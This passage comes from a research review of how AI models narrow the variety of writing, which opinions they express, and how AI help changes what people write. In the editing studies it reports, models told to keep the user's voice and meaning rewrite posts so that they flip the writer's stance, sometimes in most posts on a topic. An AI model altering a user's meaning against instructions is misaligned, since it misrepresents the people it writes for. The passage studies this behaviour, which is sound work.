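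On questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. This finding is separate from the loss of variety and less reliable, because when one of the researchers labelled 20 essays by hand, only 70% of the labels matched the automatic ones.

Two features of the study probably exaggerate the gap in main arguments. First, the human writers were invited, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to pick people who disagree. A random group of readers would repeat each other more. Second, the study used one representative argument from each model, chosen from several of its answers, which removed any variety among those answers. Neither feature seems likely to explain a difference as large as 65% versus 3%, but the difference between models and an ordinary group of people may well be smaller.

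Some models may have seen the old debates in training, so Kim and colleagues looked separately at six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some published after the training data for three of the models ended. The unique rates in these forums were 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models, a narrower gap than in the full set. The researchers caution that an unusual argument isn't necessarily a better one. In the *Times* debates, 77% of the models' main arguments overlapped with a human writer's argument, so the models were mostly repeating reasonable points.

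### Asking for variety

Kim and colleagues asked each model to write as many essays as there had been human writers, all in one response, and to make them as different as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. Gemini's share was higher than that of the human writers.

More varied answers did not necessarily include the arguments that people had made. Each model reproduced only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models reproduced 73.9%, including nearly all of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by just one. For each model, between 40% and 52% of its arguments matched nothing in the human essays, though some of these may be good arguments that the few invited writers happened not to make. Asking for variety also made the models split more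 evenly between the sides of two-sided questions, but only 66.4% of the essays took a strong position.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for a single metaphor. The most effective version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of answers that Claude Fable 5 could not classify about doubled, from 20% to roughly 40%. Those answers might contain many rare ideas or just stranger wording. The researchers did not test the quality of the metaphors.

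These results still weaken the original study's conclusion that developers needed to change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues reached it after trying min-p sampling, a rule for choosing words that its inventors designed to increase variety, and finding that most answers stayed similar. But Schaeffer and two colleagues had already reanalysed the inventors' data and found no evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence against other remedies. Rewording prompts takes little effort, and a company can do it in the system prompt so that users don't have to.

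A varied list also helps an individual reader more than it helps a population. If a thousand people each ask for ten arguments and most use the first one, their essays may still look alike.

### Have models become more varied over time?

In the repeat test, newer models showed no sign of improvement on metaphors. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the level Jiang and colleagues had reported. Asking several models added some variety, as the published figures imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between answers from different models.

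The trend is more encouraging for knowledge about the world. Researchers had 27 models write about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. Over about three years, that number rose in every model family tested except Qwen.

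GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, 2,621, but the pages that a Google search returned for the same topics averaged 3,110. Models gave more varied answers when they could consult search results. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. For topics tied to five of eight countries outside the United States, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one. Models can therefore make more claims in total and still leave out much of what people in a country have written about it.

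These results don't contradict the metaphor tests. The fact counts cover what a model mentions across many differently worded prompts, while the metaphor tests record which idea it gives when everyone asks the same thing. A model could learn many new facts and still compare time to a river.

### Why answers might narrow

Researchers have proposed at least four causes, and they have tested some much better than others.

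The first is next-word prediction, which need not narrow answers unless the system also favours the most likely words. Many systems do this by excluding unlikely words. Jiang and colleagues used a common setting, top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. If the excluded words held exactly a tenth of the probability at every step, a ten-word sentence written without this setting would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. The setting may therefore explain some of the measured similarity, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because answers remained similar when the researchers used min-p sampling and increased the randomness.

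Preference tuning has better evidence behind it. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that tuning on human feedback reduced the variety of a model's output compared with training it on example answers alone. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", the score comes from the reward model, and β (beta) sets how strongly tuning keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the usual kind of reward model, the earlier 55–45 split between a cautious and a blunt medical answer gives a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, the tuned model gives the cautious one 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.05.

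Tuning could narrow output even more if raters like text because it sounds familiar, a tendency that researchers call typicality bias. Suppose 60% of a model's metaphors use rivers, 30% use thieves and 10% use weavers, and raters rightly consider all three equally good. If raters still give typical text a bonus in proportion to the logarithm of its original probability, tuning raises those probabilities to a power and rescales them to total 100%. When that power is 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%.

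Kim and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving pairs of essays to six automated evaluators, including reward models and chatbots acting as judges. When one human essay made a common argument and another a unique one, the evaluators favoured the common argument in 59% to 75% of debates, though the 59% could be due to chance. They showed a similar preference among the models' essays. Tuning a model with such an evaluator could therefore reward common arguments. But the researchers did not test whether such tuning narrows a model's output, and some arguments may be common because they are good.

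Jiang and colleagues found another possible problem with reward models. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Among answers that people rated about equally good, the reward models' scores agreed less well with the average human rating. If a reward model scores one of two such answers higher, tuning will favour that answer even though people rate them about the same. The drop in agreement is not conclusive, however, because a correlation usually falls when there are only small differences to predict.

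Shared training data is the least tested explanation. Companies may collect much of the same text or train their models on text that other companies' models wrote, which would help explain why rival products share whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest both possibilities but could test neither, because developers keep the details of their training secret. The check on recent *Boston Review* forums tested only whether models were recalling those particular debates, so it could not detect a general similarity in their training data.

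### What tests without users leave out

Most of these tests give a model only a short question. Jiang and colleagues used English requests of at most 200 characters, with no earlier conversation. A real user asking for an essay about cleanliness might mention a hospital job or a grandmother who boiled the sheets, which would change the answer.

Kim and colleagues gave AI models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for the essay that person would write. Even with these details, when a model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, an average of only 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% for the human writers.

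Tests of models alone don't show what people do with the answers. A person who reads "time is a river" may reject it and think of something else, or may accept it and spend the effort on the next paragraph. These tests also don't show what the same person would have written without help, which might have been the same metaphor.

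## Tests of which opinions models express and add to users' text

A model's answers can vary and still favor one side, so researchers measure which opinions the answers favor separately from how varied they are. In early tests, researchers asked a model for its views, while in newer ones they give it someone else's text to edit and check whether the opinion in the text has changed.

### Putting opinion polls to a model

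The best-known early method borrows from opinion polling. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each option and treated those probabilities like the shares of a population choosing each option. This let them compare the model with the whole American public or with any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. They assumed only that a model's answers reflect the opinions of the people involved in making it, not that the model has opinions of its own.

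The comparison has to take account of the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step along the scale costs 0.1, and moving them by two steps costs 0.2. For a question with N options, the score is:

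score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is the greatest possible mismatch. Suppose poll respondents can say a tax should be cut (1), kept (2) or raised (3), and they split 40/20/40. To match a model that always picks the middle option, 40% of the answers must move up one step and 40% down one step, a distance of 0.8. To match a model that splits 20/20/60, 20% of the answers must move two steps, a distance of 0.4.

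| | Cut / keep / raise (%) | Average | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 / 20 / 40 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model that always picks the middle | 0 / 100 / 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Slanted but varied model | 20 / 20 / 60 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The model with no slant gets the worse score because it has lost all variety. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model is slanted or lacks variety.

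None of the nine models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was, and most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues warned developers against simply maximising the agreement score, since a model that copied a population perfectly would also copy its prejudices.

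### What preference tuning and reward models favour

Preference tuning seemed to make the match worse. The untuned models' answers were closest to those of people with moderate politics and lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, more agreement than was found even among Democrats.

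The published scores suggest that both slant and lost variety were involved. Between the untuned davinci and the tuned text-davinci-003, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for very conservative people and from 0.77 to 0.72 for liberals. Scores fell for every political group, as one would expect if the answers had collapsed to one option, but the larger fall among conservatives also points to a slant. However, the two models may have differed in more than their tuning, and the tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the untuned ones.

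The reward models used in tuning may be one source of the opinions that models express. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) paired survey questions with each possible answer, had seven openly available reward models score the pairs, and converted the scores into a share for each answer. How well the results matched people overall depended mostly on the reward model. The ranking of groups from best to worst matched was much more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models.

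These reward models most closely matched the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education, almost the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models. The measure may partly explain this result, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally will be closest to whichever groups are most divided, whatever their views. None of the seven reward models came from the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the results don't show what those companies' tuning rewards.

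### Forced choices and free text

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this format affects models' answers, using a popular online quiz with 62 political statements, four possible answers and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave models this quiz forced them to choose an answer. When models weren't forced to choose, three of the four GPT versions tested never picked any of the four answers. In a sample of 100 such non-answers from all the models, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

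Small changes in wording also changed the answers. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its position on the quiz's map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten such rewordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. The positions changed again when the researchers asked for open-ended answers.

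Fixed-choice tests are better evidence of which way a model leans than of how far. In the rewording test, both models' exact positions shifted, but they stayed in the same left-libertarian quarter of the map throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires, and adds that free text would be too costly for a study with millions of answers.

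Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of free text, *IssueBench*. They collected 3,916 writing requests from real chatbot conversations and removed the subject of each, leaving templates such as "write a blog about". They then combined the templates with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to make 2.49 million prompts. In late 2024, they gave a sample of these prompts to eight models and had one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, label the stance of each response.

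Most neutral requests did not produce neutral texts. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in most of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of these the stance was for or against. Few people would object to some of these stances, such as its opposition to domestic violence, but it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. It stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. The eight models behaved almost identically on most issues. The clearest exceptions were in Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen favoured China's political system more than the others did.

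On 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with visitors to a voting-advice website. The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17. On the death penalty, the models' texts leaned further against it than either party's voters did. Democrats were almost evenly split, while the models' texts against it outnumbered those in favour by about 50 percentage points. The 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole, and the website's visitors were volunteers. The cause is also uncertain. Röttger and colleagues cite Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that training models to be truthful tended to make them lean left, so a partisan slant could be a side effect of a goal that both parties share.

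Users can usually override these defaults. When asked for a text in favour of something, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote one on 167 of the 212 issues, although on 77 of those it also mentioned points against. The more strongly a model favoured something by default, the harder it was to get a wholly critical text about it.

### Editing other people's posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured what nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families add when asked to improve a finished post. This is possible because a finished post already expresses its writer's opinion, unlike a request for a blog post about the death penalty. These experiments supplied the editing curves for the team's simulations of how opinions spread.

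The models improved Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism and climate change, and drafted posts from one-sentence arguments on eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. Abortion was in both sets, making 13 topics in all. The requests were ordinary, such as "Improve the following post", and the system prompt included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. Each model produced five versions for each of three wordings of the request.

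The researchers scored the opinion in each text using five classifiers per topic. Each classifier compared the text's embedding with the average embedding of human-written texts in favour and the average of those against. The combined score ran from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the edited text's score minus the original's. For example, one user complained that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly" and added a feminist hashtag. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration by "a vocal advocate for equality", which raised the score from 0.70 to 0.97, a bias of about 0.26.

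The biases mostly went the same way across model families. Gemma 3 12B, the researchers' main example, moved posts towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" only on atheism. The shift in favour of both Clinton and Trump suggests that part of the effect is a general push towards approval rather than a consistent party preference.

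Some edits reversed a post's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these edits out of their main results because users would be unlikely to publish such posts, but counted them separately. The table gives the share of posts that changed sides in the more common direction.

| Model | Feminism: against to in favour | Climate change: against to in favour | Atheism: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|
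| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 57% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 54% | 14% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 50% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 37% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 22% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 15% | 2% |

For climate change, "in favour" means acknowledging that it is happening. On these three topics, no model flipped more than 6.4% of posts in the other direction. Some reversals look like failures to recognise sarcasm. One user wrote "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral rewrote the post to present the thinning ice as a real cause for alarm, with a hashtag calling for climate action.

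### Why atheism was an exception

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked models for a statement about each topic, to test whether the models' stated opinions predict the bias they add when editing. The correlation was 0.41, so differences in stated opinion account for about a sixth of the variation in editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

The models' own statements were favourable to atheism, but their edits tended to make users' posts less favourable to it. One user had written that Jesus "wasn't real". Gemma's improved version began "Jesus' story continues to inspire and challenge us today", and the post's score fell from 0.76 to 0.11.

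The exception may have arisen because the models changed the posts' tone. Many of the atheist posts mocked religion, and little of the argument remained once an edit had replaced the mockery with respectful language. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test this explanation. The exception also looks weaker in GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, which changed 1.5% of posts in favour of atheism to oppose it and 3.6% of posts against atheism to support it.

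Benchmarks that only measure the opinions models state can therefore miss how the same models change users' writing, or even get the direction of the change wrong. The same limitation applies to the neutrality scores that companies publish, to the extent that those scores rate a chatbot's answers and not its edits.

### Revising essays written before ChatGPT

Short posts give an editor little to work with, and it is hard to know how a careful human editor would have changed them. The study of self-driving-car essays by Abdulhai and colleagues offers a better comparison, because the students revised their own drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction, ranging from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

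The students' revisions were small and moved their essays in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in the same direction, into a region of the embedding map that contained no human-written essays. The shift was largest when the models were told to complete or expand an essay, but it also occurred when they were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

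Word counts, which do not depend on an embedding, show the same pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much each revision changed the draft's word frequencies, with 0 meaning no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Given a general instruction to revise, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 mini changed the essays nearly three times as much as the students had. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, which took out much of the first-person voice.

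The expert's comments may explain some of these changes, but they seem to have limited the changes overall, since emotional language changed even more without them.

It is less certain whether the edits changed the essays' conclusions. An embedding reflects style as well as meaning, so a more formal version of the same argument would also move on the map. The researchers say models often changed a writer's conclusion, generally in favour of self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples, such as the grammar edit that reversed a student's premise. The examples show that such changes happen but don't establish how often.

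### How far to trust the editing tests

The classifiers are the weakest part of the evidence from Tsirtsis and colleagues. They labelled about 87% of the Twitter posts correctly, but only 82% of those about feminism, where the measured changes were among the largest. Random errors would not explain why so many more posts flipped one way than the other, but a systematic error might, such as a tendency to label cheerful, polished writing as support.

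The researchers checked the method by telling Gemma to support conservative or liberal views while it edited. The bias moved as expected, and the edits' lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instructions became more conservative. This shows that the scores respond to real changes in slant, but not that a score of zero is neutral. Using a chatbot as the judge wouldn't solve this, because *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that models' judgements of a text's political stance can change when it is reworded without changing its meaning.

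Polishing changes tone a great deal. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four small models to polish messages while keeping their meaning. They then tested how well a classifier trained on human writing could still rank the messages by hostility, rudeness and other qualities. After polishing by Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier kept only 42% of its accuracy on hostility, measured by correlation with human ratings, but almost all of its accuracy on topic and on whether a message was positive or negative. In one message, the prediction that "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became a warning of "another incident" after polishing.

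After the change, a reader can no longer tell how angry the sender was, though many people would call the change an improvement and the sender may have wanted it. Retraining the classifier on polished text recovered only 39% of what it had lost on hostility. The loss was smaller when the model rewrote less. Qwen3 14B changed about 10% of the text, compared with 36% for Llama, and preserved nearly all of these signals.

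Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used human readers rather than classifiers. They asked people in the UK to rate political paragraphs without telling them that AI had helped with some. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT produced the AI-assisted versions, which the original writers could correct. These versions made the writers seem 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did.

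These figures include paragraphs that the AI wrote from a few notes or just a numerical rating. The changes were smaller when it started from the writer's full paragraph. Across 20 qualities that readers rated, the average change was 4.8 points when the AI was asked to "rewrite" the paragraph and 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" it, compared with 10.5 when it had only a rating.

Explicitly telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help. In a follow-up using bullet points, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several drafts and having reward models pick the one closest to the writer's stance reduced this to 3.4 points, but writers liked the AI's text less.

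These ratings support the finding that AI help changes the opinion a reader perceives, but not that it shifts everyone's perceived opinion in the same direction. If a supporter's post goes from 70 to 75 and an opponent's from 30 to 25, both seem more extreme and the average is still 50. A model could also make every opinion seem more extreme while moving the average towards one side. The classifier scores are still the main evidence that AI editing slants text in one direction.

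Another limitation is that the Twitter posts date from 2016 or earlier, before Trump first became president, while the models' training data covers what happened next. In one post, a user wrote that liberals disliked Trump's rise in the polls, and Ministral's version added that "Americans keep choosing him to lead". A model might treat a post about current events differently.

Most of the models in these editing tests are also small or no longer recent. Size had no consistent effect on the feminism posts, since Llama's larger model flipped fewer than its smaller one but Qwen's larger model flipped more. GPT-5.6 Luna gives the best hint of how newer commercial systems behave. It turned 19% of anti-feminist posts into feminist ones and fewer than 1% the other way. The 19% is less than a third of Gemma 3 12B's rate, but it is still a strong tilt for a model told to preserve the user's meaning.

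## Experiments on what people write with AI help

Editing tests measure how a model changes a text, but people normally decide whether to keep the changes. To account for that decision, researchers randomly give some people access to AI and others none, then compare what the two groups write. Random assignment lets the group without AI serve as a baseline.

### Better stories that resemble each other

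*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a well-known early experiment in which 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, one could request a single three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Participants could not copy and paste the ideas.

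Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%, while access to one idea raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. "Useful" meant roughly that the story suited its readers and could become a published book. Ratings rose mainly for writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand, and hardly changed for those who had scored highest.

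The stories also became more alike. On a scale of embedding similarity from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one AI idea and by 0.72 when they were offered five. The unaided stories spanned 8.1 points on this scale, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser kept every writer in their assigned group, including the 23 who were offered ideas and took none, so differences in who wanted help cannot explain the result.

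AI help can leave every writer's work at least as good as before while making the group's work less varied. Suppose five writers have plots that readers would rate 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and a chatbot offers all of them the same plot, which readers would rate 6. The three writers with weaker plots take it. The average rating rises from 5 to 6.2, but the number of different plots falls from five to three. The weakest writers gain most and the best gain nothing, as in the experiment. The loss of variety depends on the AI giving different people similar ideas, and Jiang and colleagues found that models gave similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

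Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. Whether readers are worse off depends on how much they read. Someone who reads one story gets a better story, but an editor who reads a hundred submissions sees the same ideas repeatedly. Each rater in the experiment read only six stories, two per setting, and so had little chance to notice repetition. They might have given lower novelty ratings if they had read more.

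### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

AI help can also make different groups write more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the participants to receive inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the Tab key.

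Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions, but the accepted ones supplied about 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country.

Similarity alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted texts from one country with unaided texts from the other. They expressed the changes as effect sizes (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). AI brought Indian participants' writing closer to the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22, and Americans' writing closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

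The reported significance levels overstate how certain the figures are. The main test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, although 118 people wrote all the texts. Jo and Raghavan (2026) note in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* that ordinary tests understate the uncertainty when each text is compared with many others.

Another test, which does not rely on comparing pairs of texts, also suggests that AI made Indian and American writing more alike. A classifier trained to tell Indian from American authors was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the leave request alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted requests, so the classifier could barely tell those emails apart. Grammar correction does not seem to be the reason, because AI reduced errors by a similar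 amount in both countries.

The emails also complicate the claim that writing moved towards Western styles, because some of the convergence may be towards business English rather than American culture. The most common suggestions for food and festivals were Western, such as pizza, sushi and Christmas, but those for the email were stock office phrases like "finds you well".

The cultural loss is easier to see in the descriptions. One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. An AI-assisted essay on Diwali also mentioned prosperity and lamps, but ended by describing a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would fit almost any holiday. An unaided essay on biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg and date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

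There is less evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about. Indian participants chose sushi in three texts written with AI and in none written without it. Christmas accounted for 3 of 24 choices without AI and 5 of 36 with it, nearly the same share. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without AI and 44% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

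### Essays that take no side

Unlike the previous two experiments, the user study by Abdulhai and colleagues asked people for an opinion on a disputed question, whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of the 100 American participants to write an essay alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Based on another model's classification of the essays, heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people writing alone to take no side.

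Researchers assigned access to the AI, but the people with access chose how much to use it. Of those 55 people, 28 had the AI write little or none of their essay, and the 69% figure compares only the other 27 with the control group. People who had no firm view about money, or didn't much care about the task, may have been more likely both to let the AI write the essay and to take no side. The figure therefore shows that heavy use was associated with neutral essays, but not that AI caused the whole difference.

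Random assignment would support comparing all 55 people offered the AI with the 45 who were not. If the light users had been neutral as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, because heavy users made up roughly half of them. If the AI had no effect and neutral-minded people chose to use it more, the light users would have been neutral less often than the control group, and the overall increase would be zero.

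It is still plausible that the AI contributed. Heavy users' essays clustered tightly on the embedding map, away from all the unaided essays, while light users' essays were scattered among the unaided ones. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the results as people who wrote alone, which gave them little reason to rewrite.

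Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem more extreme, but their writers had already given the AI a position, in a paragraph, notes or a rating. When a person pastes in only a question, the model has no position to work from and is likely to give a balanced answer, which could explain the neutral essays. AI help could therefore make stated opinions sound stronger and leave unstated ones out, though no experiment here compared the two situations directly.

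### How large is the loss of variety?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a combined effect size of 0.334, which means AI users' work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If one similarity score were drawn at random from each group, the AI users' score would be higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

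This effect is small, and most people would not notice it by reading a few texts. It is fairly secure, though, since it held up under different analyses. Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave out null ones, did not explain it.

An earlier meta-analysis found a much larger loss of variety, which infoDOCKET's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) reports as 0.86. At that size, the AI users' similarity score would be the higher one about 73% of the time. The two analyses agree on the direction, but the gap between their estimates is a reason not to treat 0.334 as a constant. The earlier analysis also put the improvement in individual performance at 0.27, while *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, which covers 44 studies, put it at 0.54 and warned of possible publication bias. These gains can't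 be subtracted from the loss of variety, because the gains are measured relative to the spread of quality ratings and the loss relative to the spread of similarity scores.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that AI made output most uniform when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The effect was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible solutions, so users probably rely more on the predictable ones that AI suggests. Many policy questions look more like defined problems than open tasks.

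In a few studies, people's ideas remained more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider this finding preliminary.

### Paying people to be original

Participants in many of these experiments had little reason to write differently from each other. Jo and Raghavan tested the effect of rewarding originality in two trials with preregistered analysis plans. In one, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. The researchers randomly gave half of each group a chat assistant based on GPT-5 mini. They also offered half the participants a bonus for originality, paid only to the most original entries, and the other half a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

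Among AI users, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but those changes could be due to chance. In both trials, AI users' writing was still less varied than that of people writing alone. The bonus group was also told to stand out in a competition, while the others were told to earn an A in a writing class, so some of the effect may come from the instructions rather than the money.

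People paid for originality still used the AI, but they kept less of what it wrote. In the typical pitch, 67% of short word sequences came from the AI with the originality bonus, compared with 87% with the quality bonus. Editing seemed to help much more than spending longer on prompts. Story writers paid for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, with little benefit. Technical quality fell modestly, and pitches with the same quality score were still more varied when the writers had been paid for originality.

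Editing made the texts less alike even without that bonus. Most AI users requested a complete draft at some point, and the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the final texts were. Many of the draft stories opened with some version of "I woke up". Tests that examine only a model's output, such as those by Jiang and colleagues, will therefore overstate the uniformity that reaches readers when people revise. But revision changed the wording more than the substance. The final stories shared hardly more phrases than stories written without AI, but they were still closer in content and style, as measured by embeddings.

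People who had used AI more kept more of its text, and their writing was more alike. This is only a correlation, and experienced users may have been aiming for something other than originality.

### When more people use the same AI

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with one in which nobody does. Real populations are mixed, and Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how variety changes as the share of users grows. They measure variety as the average difference between two texts drawn at random. If a share x of people use AI, both texts are unaided with probability (1 − x)², both are AI-assisted with probability x², and there is one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). So:

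variety = (1 − x)² × U + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

U is the average difference between two unaided texts, A is the same average for two AI-assisted texts, and M is the same average for one text of each kind. The table uses invented values to show two possible patterns, both with U at 0.60.

| Share using AI | Similar AI texts (A = 0.40, M = 0.60) | More varied AI texts (A = 0.55, M = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
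| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.55 |

In the middle column, only a quarter of the eventual loss has occurred when half the population uses AI. In the right-hand column, variety rises slightly at first, because AI-assisted texts are unlike anything people write alone, then falls once such texts become the norm. A study of early adopters could therefore find little harm, or even a benefit, and still poorly predict what would happen if everyone used AI.

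Nguyen and colleagues collected 4,400 short texts, most of them from more than 2,000 paid participants. Some tasks were to write a three-to-five-sentence story containing three given words, and others were to propose a creative hypothesis, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer, and less when they edited an AI draft or wrote a draft for the AI to finish.

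Variety depended greatly on who wrote the final text. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answer themselves, the hypotheses at full adoption were more varied than unaided ones, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing. Using five models, each with a range of personas, also preserved more variety in most cases. The result for hypotheses is an exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis, since generating hypotheses is also a task with a defined problem.

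The researchers also tested whether letting people choose to use AI help affected variety. When they offered participants a finished AI answer, half accepted, and variety was 84% of the unaided level. Mixing texts from the assigned groups in the same proportion gave 83%. The figures were also close for AI drafts and AI ideas. Choice made little difference to variety in this task, but quality ratings were lower than expected from the mixture in all three cases. This test can't show what caused the neutral essays about money, because taking a side is a different outcome from variety.

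### From paid writing tasks to public debate

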